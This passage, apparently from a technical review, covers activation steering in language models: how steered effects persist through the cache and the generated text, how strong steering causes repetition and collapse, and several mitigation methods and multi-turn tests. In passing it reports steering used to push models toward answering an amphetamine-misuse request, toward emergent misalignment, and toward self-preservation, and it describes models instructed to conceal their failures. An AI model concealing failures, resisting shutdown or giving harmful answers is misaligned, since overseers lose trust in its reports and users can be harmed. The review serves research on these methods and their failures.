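The model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits produced this result about 2% of the time. Under the first set of rules, the effect fell by 94% when one attention connection was blocked, between the edited token and the point where the model computed the next state. The visible text still gave the original value, so a later token had evidently read the hidden, edited value through attention.

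The effect then lasted as the model wrote its own states. Under the second set of rules, about 86% of outputs followed the edited value at each of the next three states. Fewer did under the first set, but still more than expected by chance. The effect may have begun in the cache and continued through the text, because once the model had written a state based on the edited value, that text could carry the change forward.

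This case was favourable because training had taught the model to look up exactly the value that the team edited. A vector for politeness or sentiment might not give later tokens anything so specific to attend to. But Belitsky and colleagues changed the cached entries of a single prompt token in models without such training and got much longer answers. Berg and Kaiser also found that the cache could influence a later choice between two places when the text was identical.

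How much each route contributes therefore seems to depend on the behaviour. For language and refusal, the first few words may be enough. For the hidden state in the trained model, the cache had to carry the value until the model wrote the next state. For the formatting result, steering may have changed the style of the opening, which then shaped the rest of the solution, or the model may have drawn directly on the altered prompt token when it wrote the final line.

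Late onset also limits when short prefixes can work. Near the threshold strength, the switch to Chinese needed 96 tokens of continuous steering. A five-token prefix at that strength would end long before any Chinese appeared, so the text would contain nothing to sustain the switch. Short prefixes should work best when the steering is strong enough to change the opening, or when later tokens are likely to attend to the edited one.

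### An experiment to separate the cache from the text

The two explanations could be separated by combining each kind of text with each kind of cache. A researcher would steer a short prefix, let the model write for a while, and also produce an unsteered answer to the same prompt. This gives four starting points:

| | Cache with traces of steering | Clean cache |
|---|---|---|
| Text written under steering | A | B |
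| Text written without steering | C | D |

Run A applies steering during the prefix and then turns it off. In run B, the model rereads the text from run A without steering, which rebuilds a clean cache. In run C, it reads the unsteered text with steering applied at the prefix positions. Run D uses no steering. Before continuing, all four runs would process the same neutral token with steering off, so that steering no longer acted directly on the model.

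The model would then continue from each starting point, and a judge would score the behaviour. Suppose the final answer had the desired format in 70% of outputs from A, 60% from B, 20% from C and 10% from D. Comparing B with D would put the text's effect at 50 percentage points. Comparing A with B, or C with D, would put the cache's effect at 10 points. If those two estimates differed, the cache's effect would depend on the text.

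When A and B write freely, a small effect of the cache can change one word and, through it, the rest of the text, which complicates the comparison. The researcher should also feed A and B the same continuation and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. Any difference must then come from the cache. Measuring it after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would show how quickly the cache's influence fades.

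Rebuilding the cache at different times after steering stops would show whether the effect depends first on the cache and later on the generated text. If an immediate rebuild removed the effect but a rebuild 100 tokens later did not, the altered cache would have started the change and the text would have sustained it. If even the late rebuild removed it, the model would still be relying on the altered entries. The experiment should include random vectors of the same length, since any large edit might disturb the cache enough to change later words.

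The final-answer formats would be a particularly useful test, because the opening of a solution does not obviously determine the format of its last line. Liu's language switch would be a good comparison, because the text alone is already known to be enough in that case.

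## How strong steering makes text break down

The text and the cache can carry damage forward just as they carry a steered behaviour. Strong steering can make an unsuitable token more likely than any sensible one. Once that token is in the text, the model predicts the next one from a slightly worse context under the same steering, so another unsuitable token becomes more likely. An answer can therefore start normally and become incoherent a few words later, even though α stays constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the prompt stops mattering at enormous strengths, but this breakdown happens at far lower ones.

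### How a bad context leads to a worse one

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of long stories modelled on Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, measures how the quality of the preceding text affects what a model writes next. A judge model rated 82% of continuations as clean when the preceding text was fully clean, but only 28% when it was fully degenerate. Part of this drop comes from ordinary language modelling, since training rewards a model for continuing text in the same style. The 28% also shows that models sometimes recover without help.

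*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested how loops start in a model without steering. The researchers generated 1,000 texts and, in those that fell into a loop, found where the phrase began to repeat. They replaced the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's two most likely candidates, and let the model continue. The repetition rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% when the model sampled its tokens, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when it always chose the most likely token.

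The second result is better evidence because a model that always picks the most likely token would have repeated the same loop without the replacement, while a model that samples might have escaped some loops on a second try anyway. Two tokens were therefore often enough to determine whether a loop formed. Steering would continue after the replacement, so the model might start looping again.

Feedback may not be the only cause of loops. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists other explanations, including repetition in the training data. The paper itself links looping to a collapse in the geometry of the model's internal states.

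### A repetition loop, word by word

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a collapsed answer from Gemma 2 2B. A user who wants to misuse prescription amphetamines asks which symptoms to describe to a doctor. The researchers used MERA, a method that sets the strength separately for each token, to steer the model towards answering. The model wrote "Here are some common amphe here for the Here Here", with every fragment after "common" in bold.

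The first four words are a normal opening, and "symptoms" would follow naturally. Instead, the model starts the word "amphetamines" in bold and breaks off after five letters. Few ordinary sentences continue from there, so the context does little to determine the next word, and steering probably has more influence on it. The model then repeats the bold type and the opening word, "Here", and each repetition makes another more likely.

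A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a word starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 at each step, and every copy already in the text multiplies those odds by 4. Steering multiplies them by a further 20. In the formula for steered probabilities, α is in the exponent, so doubling α squares this factor, from 20 to 400. The word's chance of coming next is then:

| Copies already in the text | No steering | Steering at α | Steering at 2α |
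|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 7.4% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 24.2% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 56.1% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 83.7% | 99.0% |

At α, the word first appears after about 50 tokens on average, so a short test could miss the loop. At 2α, the loop starts almost at once. In real models, the rate of repeated output can also rise steeply with steering strength. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which steers models towards self-preservation, Qwen3 8B produced endless repeated output in over 30% of cases at a coefficient of 3 and over 60% at 4.

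The steering vector may favour a particular word. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) uses a vector for analogies to steer Gemma 2 9B as it explains how computers open an internet connection. Steering worked at α = 1, but at α = 2 the model repeated "Imagine" in a loop. An analogy may well open with "Imagine", and that word accounted for about 10% of the vector's length. A constant vector promotes the word at every token, even though an answer needs it only once.

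To address this, the study orthogonalises the vector, which means removing the part that points in an unwanted direction. The orthogonalised vector produced no such loop in one example from each of seven models. Those examples stop at about 350 characters, so they are weak evidence about long answers.

### Collapse by repetition and by truncation

The most systematic study of these failures is *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It examines open-ended answers that Llama 3.1 8B gives when steered with the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. The study distinguishes repetition collapse, where the output repeats itself, from truncation collapse, where it ends too early, and sets a numerical criterion for each.

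Truncation can happen without feedback, because a single end-of-text token ends the answer. It can still become more likely the longer an answer needs to be. If steering gives the end-of-text token a 0.5% chance at every step, about 90% of answers will get past 20 tokens, but only about 8% will reach 500.

Across seven behaviours relevant to alignment, collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions. The risk depended not only on steering strength but also on the behaviour and on whether the model was steered towards or away from it. A limit on α that is safe for one behaviour in one direction could therefore be too high for another behaviour or for the opposite direction.

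In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, such as evil, humorous and sycophantic. In both models, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. They argue that this is because amplification pushes the model towards text it would rarely write, while suppression moves it towards neutral answers. If so, which direction harms coherence more should depend on the model's usual behaviour, and suppressing a trait the model normally shows could do more harm than amplifying it.

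### Steering only the early tokens

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* also tests a simple remedy, which is to steer only the early tokens:

α_t = α for the first K tokens, and 0 afterwards

Limiting the duration of steering while keeping its strength fixed reduced collapse in Llama 3.1 8B and preserved the effect of steering. Zhu and Zhu's results with short prefixes on other models are consistent with this finding, although they measured lost accuracy, not collapse.

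Stopping steering early can keep many bad tokens from accumulating, but it can't repair text that has already broken down, because a degenerate context tends to produce more degenerate text. K therefore has to be long enough to establish the behaviour but shorter than the time to collapse. For behaviours that appear late, such as Liu's switch to Chinese near its threshold, there may be no such K.

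### Keeping activations within their usual range

In-Distribution Steering (IDS), the method of Vogels and colleagues, continues throughout the answer but changes α at every token. It starts from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, and records the activations at the last token. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces these to the few directions in which they vary most. IDS then chooses

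α = the largest value for which d(P(h + αv)) ≤ ε

Here P reduces activations to fewer dimensions, and d is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the recorded activations, which gives less weight to directions in which they vary widely. 95% of the recorded activations lie within the distance ε. IDS therefore sets a fixed limit on how unusual a steered activation can become, and lets the steering strength vary.

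For example, suppose two dimensions remain, the average is at (0, 0), ε is 5, and each unit of α adds 2 to the first coordinate. A token at (−10, 3) gets α = 7, which moves it to (4, 3), exactly 5 from the average. A token at (2, 3) is already close and gets α = 1. A token at (6, 3) is too far along the steering direction and gets α = −1, which moves it back to (4, 3). No value of α can bring a token at (−10, 6) within 5 of the average, so IDS uses α = 5, which moves it as close as possible, to (0, 6).

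The team compared IDS with MERA and with fixed steering on six models and three open-ended tasks. In their score, 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the desired behaviour, and −1 means that it spoiled every answer that had it. The averages were:

| Method | Score, all tasks | Perplexity, all tasks | Score, refusal task | Perplexity, refusal task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
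| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 | −0.22 | 14.5 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

IDS had the best overall score and avoided the breakdown seen with MERA. But on the refusal task, fixed steering at α = 1 did almost as well as IDS and gave more fluent text by this measure. IDS did better overall because of the other two tasks, hallucination and short-sighted choices about rewards, where fixed steering had little effect.

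Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse to larger average steering factors. Their figures for Gemma 2 2B only partly support this. MERA's average factor was almost the same on all three tasks (0.27 to 0.28), but perplexity was 6.1 on hallucination, 3.9 on rewards and 18.1 on refusal. IDS used an even larger average factor on rewards, 0.33, without collapsing. As in the ICML study, the same strength could do severe damage when steering one behaviour but none when steering another. Vogels and colleagues also calibrated MERA on a spam-filtering task, which may have given it a poor setting for refusal.

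IDS has a weakness in long outputs because it defines the usual range of activations from the ends of prompts but applies it to generated tokens, whose activations may normally fall in a different range. In these experiments, P also kept only 40% of the variation, so an activation could look typical in the reduced space but be unusual in the 60% that was discarded.

### Steering only as far as a target

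Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measure each token's position along the steering direction and leave it alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary. Let v̂ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and ρ = h · v̂ the token's position. A classifier trained on good and bad responses supplies the boundary m. If ρ is below m, one of two rules applies:

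target: h ← h + (s − ρ)·v̂

mirror: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)·v̂

The target rule moves each token it changes to a fixed position s. The mirror rule shifts a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary m, and at α = 1 it reflects the token to the other side. With m = 0 and s = 10, the target rule moves tokens at −1 and −8 to 10, while the mirror rule at α = 1 moves them to 1 and 8. Both rules leave a token at 5 unchanged, but a fixed vector of length 12 would push it to 17.

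The team instructed Llama 3.3 70B to conceal its own failures or to dismiss distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion at every prompt and output token. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. MMLU accuracy is in per cent:

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
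| Fixed strength | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The mirror rule preserved knowledge best but restored less honesty and compassion. Part of its advantage may come from steering less. The target rule did worse than fixed steering on MMLU when the goal was honesty. In Llama, neutral text falls near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule also steered exam questions that needed no correction.

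The limits were also loose at these settings. For honesty, the mirror rule used α = 4, which would move the token at −8 to 56. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is for whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. Still, neither rule kept activations within their usual range, which IDS tries to do.

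The clearest sign of collapse came from fixed steering towards compassion. At coefficients of 4 and above, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024, so most answers probably did not end on their own. The target and mirror rules kept answers at or below their normal length. On Qwen3.6 27B, though, fixed steering gave the best honesty score, 80, against 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule. Coherence was 92 or 93 for all three. Herbster and colleagues show that selective steering can protect a model's knowledge, but they do not show that it always produces more of the desired behaviour at the same coherence.

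### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. Aparin and Gaintseva compare six methods that control the two separately. Their most general formula is

h′ = β‖h‖ · (γ·v̂ + √(1 − γ²)·w)

where γ is the chosen cosine with the steering direction and w is a vector of length 1 along the part of h at right angles to it. β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one. With β = 1, this is a pure rotation that gives every token the same angle to v̂ and preserves its length.

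Suppose a stream of length 100 starts at right angles to v̂, and γ is 0.7. Rotation gives it a component of 70 along v̂ and shrinks the original content from 100 to 71. Setting β = 1.2 raises these to 84 and 86. A third method, matched addition, reaches the same angle by adding 98 along v̂, which leaves the original content at 100 and increases the total length to 140.

Strictly preserving the activation vector's length was not always the most stable choice. At high γ, rotation greatly increased perplexity and reduced MMLU accuracy, while matched addition often did less damage at the same angle. The 1.8-fold improvement in perplexity mentioned earlier came from setting β = 1.2 at γ = 0.7. Since 1.2 was the largest value tested, the best value may be higher.

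Changes in activation length can't fully explain the breakdown, because restoring the original length made little difference when Aparin and Gaintseva used ordinary addition with a constant α. Preserving length hurt most when they also forced every token to the same large angle. A constant α turns some tokens much less than others, which may leave enough of them nearly intact to keep the text coherent.

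### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that text breaks down because the residual stream mixes information from many parts of the model, so that a vector taken from it also amplifies noise. They look for attention heads, the units that each perform one attention calculation within a layer, that produce the persona. Each head gets the score

sᵢ = (head i's share of the steering vector) · (the whole attention layer's steering vector)

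Three attention heads stood out in each of the two models, in layer 14 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen. Steering only those heads produced the persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The team compared coherence at matching levels of the trait, so a weaker effect alone does not explain the benefit. The same heads worked for all six personas, but they mainly control style, and other behaviours may depend on other parts of the model.

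### What each measure misses

Perplexity can mean two things in this research. Aparin and Gaintseva had the steered model predict passages from Wikipedia. The model never had to continue from its own mistakes, so their figures can't show whether a longer residual stream prevents loops. Izawa and colleagues had the unsteered model score the steered model's text. This can detect strange words, but it can also give repetitive text a good score, because a loop is easy to predict. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* calls models' tendency to give high probability to dull, repetitive text the "likelihood trap".

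Suppose a 500-token answer begins with 20 nonsensical tokens, each with a probability of 0.1%, and then repeats one word 480 times, each time with a probability of 99%. Its perplexity would be only about 1.3, which is better (lower) than a sensible answer would score and better than any average in the comparison of IDS with other methods.

When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B to amplify or suppress personas, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, but coherence fell much faster under amplification. MMLU scores changed by less than half a per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the written answers incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell modestly, and only after coherence had dropped.

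Repetition counts depend on what they count. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a detector of adjacent repeated words, long runs of one character and very short answers with a measure of vocabulary. The vocabulary measure is the share of distinct words in the text, relative to unsteered text. The two disagreed sharply:

| Steering coefficient | Outputs flagged by the detector | Vocabulary relative to unsteered text |
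|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 30.6% | 0.95 |
| +500 | 0% | 0.35 |

At a steering strength of +500, the text repeated whole phrases but never the same word twice in a row, so the detector did not flag it. At −1000, nearly a third of outputs failed, but average vocabulary stayed almost normal. Neither the detector nor the vocabulary average would catch nonsense that is varied and grammatical.

A behaviour score can also miss that the text has broken down. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), strong steering in the later layers of Qwen3.5 2B reliably switched the output from English to Chinese but made it increasingly repetitive. A test that only identifies the language would count repetitive Chinese text as a success.

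Judge models can recognise many of these failures, but what counts as coherence depends on their instructions. Herbster and colleagues had their judge score fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. Under honesty steering, the target rule scored 87 for coherence, although the same setting lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Izawa and colleagues instructed their judge to count hallucinations against coherence, so successful steering towards hallucination lowers the coherence score even if every sentence is clear.

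Excluding answers from the evaluation can also hide damage. Unfinished responses may be the ones that got stuck repeating themselves, so a study that drops them should report how many there were along with the scores.

### How a coherence filter changes the result

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector from the change in a model's activations after training on insecure code. They found that steering the unmodified model with this vector made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their main measure is the number of answers that are harmful and score above 50 for coherence, divided by the total number of prompts.

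As steering strength rose, this measure first increased and then fell. Cao and colleagues report that the outputs were degenerating at the strengths where it fell, and the filter was removing answers because they no longer made sense. The fall is therefore not evidence that very strong steering makes the model safer.

Suppose a judge could still recognise harmful content in broken text, and 100 answers at each of two strengths gave these results:

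| | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 95 | 30 |
| Harmful answers | 60 | 90 |
| Harmful and coherent answers | 57 | 27 |
| Harmful share of coherent answers | 60% | 90% |

Cao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and by this measure misalignment falls from 57% to 27%. Without the coherence filter, it rises from 60% to 90%, and it rises just as much among coherent answers alone. The filtered measure shows how often a user would receive a usable harmful answer. The share among coherent answers better shows whether the model still tends to refuse when it can write coherently, but it becomes unreliable when few coherent answers remain.

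## Steering across many turns and very long runs

A steering strength that leaves one reply coherent can still make a conversation incoherent. Each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next one, which is steered with the same strength α. The strength per token stays constant, but the number of steered tokens grows with every turn, and so does the total amount of steering.

Suppose each reply has 300 tokens and each user message has 50, and steering acts only on the replies. The first reply starts from a cache with no altered entries. When the tenth reply starts, 2,700 of the 3,200 earlier tokens (84%) have altered entries.

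Cache entries altered by steering carry over to later turns only if the software keeps the cache. Some systems do, while others store only the text and process the whole conversation again for each reply. Reprocessing with steering off gives every reply a clean cache, although the words of earlier replies still reflect the steering. Reprocessing with steering on alters every earlier token again, including those in the user's messages. Belitsky and colleagues change the cache only once, which avoids adding new edits as the text grows.

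### Repetition over ten turns

Herbster and colleagues chose their steering strengths on single replies, then used nearly the same settings in conversations. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dismissive and steered it back towards compassion at every token, while a second, unsteered copy of the model played a distressed user. They ran 40 of these ten-turn conversations.

All three methods restored compassion, but coherence declined over the ten turns under fixed-strength steering. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Repetition rose less under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule. Both rules do not steer tokens that are already on the right side of the boundary.

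The steered activations were far from their usual position throughout the conversation but did not move further away as it went on, so the growing repetition probably came from the context. The test can't separate the cache's effect from the text's, and the simulated user may have contributed by answering repetitive replies with similar messages.

Honesty steering held up better than compassion steering. In 20 five-turn conversations, all three methods kept the text coherent, and repetition within replies stayed below 5%. But these conversations were only half as long as the compassion ones, so they don't show that honesty is a safer target.

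Steering only the replies would avoid steering the user's messages, but it can lose much of the effect. In the single-reply tests on Llama, it cut the honesty score under fixed-strength steering from 75 to 38 and the compassion score from 78 to 62. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the harmful instruction before the model starts to answer. Steering only the replies may lose less of the effect when no instruction opposes the steering.

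### Twenty turns on five concepts

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* follows conversations for 20 turns and keeps the cache throughout. The paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), tries to remove irrelevant content from the steering vector. If most examples of a concept also share a topic, a plain difference of means contains that topic too, and steering adds it at every token. CCS builds its vector in four steps:

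1. It averages the activations for each of many concepts, then averages those results to get a common centre.
2. It subtracts the centre from the target concept's average, which gives a first version of the vector, δ.
3. It computes A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts), where S measures how widely a concept's activations spread around the centre, and r sets how heavily to penalise spread shared with other concepts. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target spreads widely and the others do not.
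4. It keeps only the part of δ that lies along the first k of these directions.

In a separate test, the researchers drew about 90% of the examples for each concept from one group of topics. Steering with δ alone then scored 46% lower than with balanced examples, while CCS scored 12% lower.

For the conversations, they steered Qwen3 8B towards five AxBench concepts: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics and islands. They tuned every steering method on the first turn, then continued with a fixed series of follow-up questions that relied on the earlier replies. Each reply could have up to 300 tokens, so the last could follow as many as 5,700 tokens of steered text.

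A judge model scored concept and fluency from 0 to 2, and a reply passed with at least 1 on each. The figures below compare the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three:

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
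| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive activation addition is the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. RepE builds its vector differently but adds it the same way. Linear-AcT transforms activations across several layers.

With the system prompt, the model stayed fluent but gradually stopped following it. When steered with contrastive activation addition, the model mentioned the concept as often as before but fell into repetition loops.

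The fall from 36% to 10% is weaker evidence of build-up than it looks, because the chosen strength was already harming fluency in the first three turns, when only 65% of replies were fluent. CCS is a clearer example. At the same strength throughout, its share of fluent replies fell from 98% in the early turns to 83% later.

Its lead over the system prompt at the end is uncertain. Each method had only 30 conversations, so the last three turns contain 90 replies per method, and the gap between 80% and 71% is about eight replies. After the first turn, the judge also stopped checking whether replies answered the question, so a model that wrote fluently about islands whatever the user asked would pass. The models always chose the most likely token, with no penalty for repetition, which makes loops more likely than in ordinary use. The researchers suggest that conversations beyond 20 turns may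 need a steering strength that fades.

Steering can also lose its effect over a conversation while the text stays coherent. *DIAL* (2026) trains a steering method that acts on every token and tests it in ten-turn conversations on AxBench requests. From the second turn onwards, its overall score was 0.65 lower than when the model received the same requests separately. By the tenth turn the score had fallen to 0.75, still well above the 0.16 without steering.

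Training on longer contexts mostly solved this problem. The researchers put one to four unrelated turns in front of half the training requests and changed nothing else. The score then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. Much of the original decline therefore came from training only on single replies, and a method fitted or tuned on first turns may have the same weakness.

### Changing the target midway

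A long conversation may also need a different behaviour halfway through. Swapping one steering vector for another changes the steering immediately, but the earlier replies remain in the context in the old style. Those replies can weaken the effect of a new written instruction, because the model attends to both.

Some methods intervene in attention itself, as Kang, Liu and colleagues propose in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, store an instruction as extra keys and values outside the visible conversation:

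1. They run a description of the desired style through the model and save its keys and values at a few layers, five of 48 in Qwen3 30B. This is the memory bank.
2. At selected attention heads, the model attends to the conversation and to the bank separately, which gives two outputs.
3. The method mixes the two outputs, giving each a weight proportional to e^β.
4. When the target changes, a new bank replaces the old one. The transcript stays the same.

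For the bank,

β = log(average of e^score over the bank's entries) + gain

where the scores are ordinary attention scores and the gain is the steering strength. The conversation's β is the same average over its own tokens, without a gain.

Using an average instead of a sum keeps the bank's weight from shrinking just because the conversation gets longer. Suppose a 100-token instruction sits among 9,900 other tokens, all with equal scores. Ordinary attention gives the instruction 1% of the weight. A bank with the same scores and no gain gets 50% at the selected heads, however long the conversation becomes. For Qwen3, the team used an approximation that fixes the conversation's β at zero, which also prevents this shrinkage.

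The team tested style changes in 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. Partway through, the simulated user asked for a new style, such as anxious instead of dismissive. GPT-4o mini scored the later replies for both styles, and the team measured the change by subtracting the old style's score from the new one's. On Llama 3.1 8B, this difference was 1.55 for contrastive activation addition, 1.52 for Memory Inception, and 1.18 for an instruction given once at the start. Reply quality was 7.3, 7.0 and 7.6, respectively.

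On Qwen3 30B, Liu and colleagues report a clear lead for Memory Inception, but their detailed results don't support it. These cover six style changes at three lengths, and the simple averages of those 18 results are in the last two columns:

| Method | Change, as reported overall | Change, average of detailed results | Quality, average of detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance beyond the user's request | – | 0.35 | 8.5 |
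| Instruction given once at the start | 0.44 | 0.39 | 8.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.53 | 0.81 | 8.4 |
| Memory Inception | 0.82 | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| New instruction written at the change | – | 0.84 | 8.1 |

Unequal numbers of conversations could explain part of the difference between the two sets of averages. Still, contrastive activation addition did better than Memory Inception in ten of the 18 cases. The main comparison also held the visible prompt fixed to keep memory use equal. When the team instead wrote a new instruction at the change, it worked about as well as either form of steering. On this evidence, a user who can add a sentence to the conversation has little reason to prefer the memory bank.

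Reply quality also fell with conversation length on the hardest changes. For the change from dismissive to anxious, Memory Inception scored 6.3 for quality at 8 turns, 4.8 at 16 and 4.0 at 24. For the reverse change, quality fell from 7.3 to 4.2. The bank holds a fixed set of entries, but this doesn't prevent damage from building up in the text.

How quickly a written instruction loses its influence also depends on the model. In another test, the team put 8,000 to 24,000 tokens of text in the opposite style before the conversation. With the longest text, an instruction to be dismissive had no visible effect on Qwen3. The model scored 1.0 out of 10 for keeping to the style, compared with 1.7 under Memory Inception. On Llama, the same kind of instruction scored 8.5, compared with 3.9 for Memory Inception and 1.2 for contrastive activation addition.

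### A story that feeds on itself

By far the longest of these runs come from an art installation. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* has Llama 3.2 3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm. The model starts from the opening paragraph and adds a passage of up to 150 tokens at each step. The longest runs have 8,464 steps, or up to about 1.3 million tokens, but its context holds only the last 10 to 100 passages.

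The researchers wanted the story's intensity to follow the novel's. An artist rated each of Conrad's 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort scale of wind strength, from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The researchers stretched or compressed the sequence of ratings to set a target for every step. They also trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict the ratings from the language model's activations.

The steering vector was a difference of means between calm and stormy passages. The researchers tried 224 combinations of layer and relative strength, with g from 0.05 to 0.5, and kept eight that covered the range from calm to storm with acceptable coherence. They then compared four ways of writing the story:

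- no steering, with only a general instruction to continue the story;
- prompting, which adds a description of the target wind force at every step;
- static steering, which uses whichever of the eight settings had come closest to the target in short tests;
- adaptive steering, which writes one candidate passage with each setting and keeps the one whose probe score is closest to the target.

The results were:

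| Method | Correlation with target | Average error, in Beaufort levels | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 50% |
| Prompting | 0.36 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 1.4 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 0.6 | 58% |

The correlations come from 81 runs per method, and the degeneration rates come from the 529-step runs. The number of passages the model could see had little effect on how well steering followed the target.

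The score of 0.96 is partly circular because the same probe chose the passages and measured the result, so the artist also rated 182 passages, shuffled and without context, 26 of them Conrad's own. The artist's ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. On the generated text, they agreed with the probe at 0.80. When the artist rated Conrad's paragraphs again, the new ratings agreed with the old ones at only 0.74, so one could hardly expect closer agreement with the probe.

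The human check supports the advantage over prompting, but part of the advantage over static steering may come from choosing among eight candidates instead of having only one. Selecting among eight prompted passages would show how much of the control comes from selection alone.

A judge model classified the degenerate passages. The text often drifted from the story under all four methods, with invented characters or scenes on land. Incoherent language was most common under static steering. The model also broke off to speak as an AI assistant, for example by refusing to continue or giving a crisis hotline number, but this happened almost only under steering.

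Half of the passages were degenerate without steering, and steering raised that share by 8 to 15 percentage points. Most of the problem therefore comes from a small model reading its own output for hundreds of steps. The system supplied the recent passages as text and steered only the newest token, so altered cache entries probably did not carry over from one passage to the next. That would mean the damage built up through the generated text.

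### Trying to repair the story

In the longest runs, with 100 passages of context, 79–92% of passages were degenerate without a filter, which is worse than a simple linear estimate predicts. If the share of clean continuations fell linearly from 82% after clean contexts to 28% after degenerate ones, a story would settle at 61% clean and 39% degenerate passages, because a context that is 61% clean would produce clean passages at the same rate. Stories may recover from some kinds of damage less often than the average suggests. For instance, once the story has moved to another ship with a new crew, every later passage can be fluent and still be wrong.

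The researchers tested whether steering could also repair the text. They built a second vector, which pointed from degenerate passages towards Conrad's prose, and trained another probe to detect degeneration. On 1,800 contexts that contained at least two degenerate passages out of ten, they compared three remedies with no intervention:

| Remedy | Change in clean continuations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
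| Reject a passage that the probe flags and try again, up to eight times | +14.6 points | 12.0 to 17.3 |
| The same, with corrective steering on each retry | +13.7 points | 10.9 to 16.4 |
| Corrective steering always on, without the probe | +1.8 points | −0.9 to 4.4 |

Always-on corrective steering had no clear effect, and adding it to the retries did not help. The vector was applied weakly, at a relative strength of 0.05, but greater strength would not have helped. In tests that started from degenerate passages, the judge rated 83% of continuations as clean without steering, 78% at a strength of 0.05 and 10% at 0.5. By the probe's scores, however, strong steering had removed the degeneration. Steering had evidently moved the activations into the range the probe classifies as clean without making the text clean. A probe that is useful for choosing among passages can therefore give a misleading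 measure of the effect of steering along a related direction.

Retrying helped most when the context contained assistant-style text (a gain of 19.0 points) and least when it contained incoherent language (5.3 points). This fits how repetition loops form, because a second attempt continues from the same broken words as the first.

Filtering throughout a run had a larger effect, since it kept degenerate passages out of the context from the start. The researchers added the degeneration probe to adaptive steering, which then discarded the candidates the probe flagged and chose the remaining one closest to the target. In the runs of 8,464 steps, this reduced the share of degenerate passages from 79–92% to 19–50%, and the benefit lasted to the end. On average, the probe rejected about three of the eight candidates at each step.

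The filter made the story follow its target less closely, and in the 529-step runs the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79, about the same as with static steering and no filter. Most of the loss came at calm targets. The intensity probe had often rated passages as calm when they had drifted away from the story, and once the filter removed them, few genuinely calm candidates remained.

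## Models that correct themselves while being steered

When steering pushes a long answer off topic, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes breaks off in the middle of the irrelevant passage, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returns to the question while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) named this recovery endogenous steering resistance (ESR) in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

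### How often models recover

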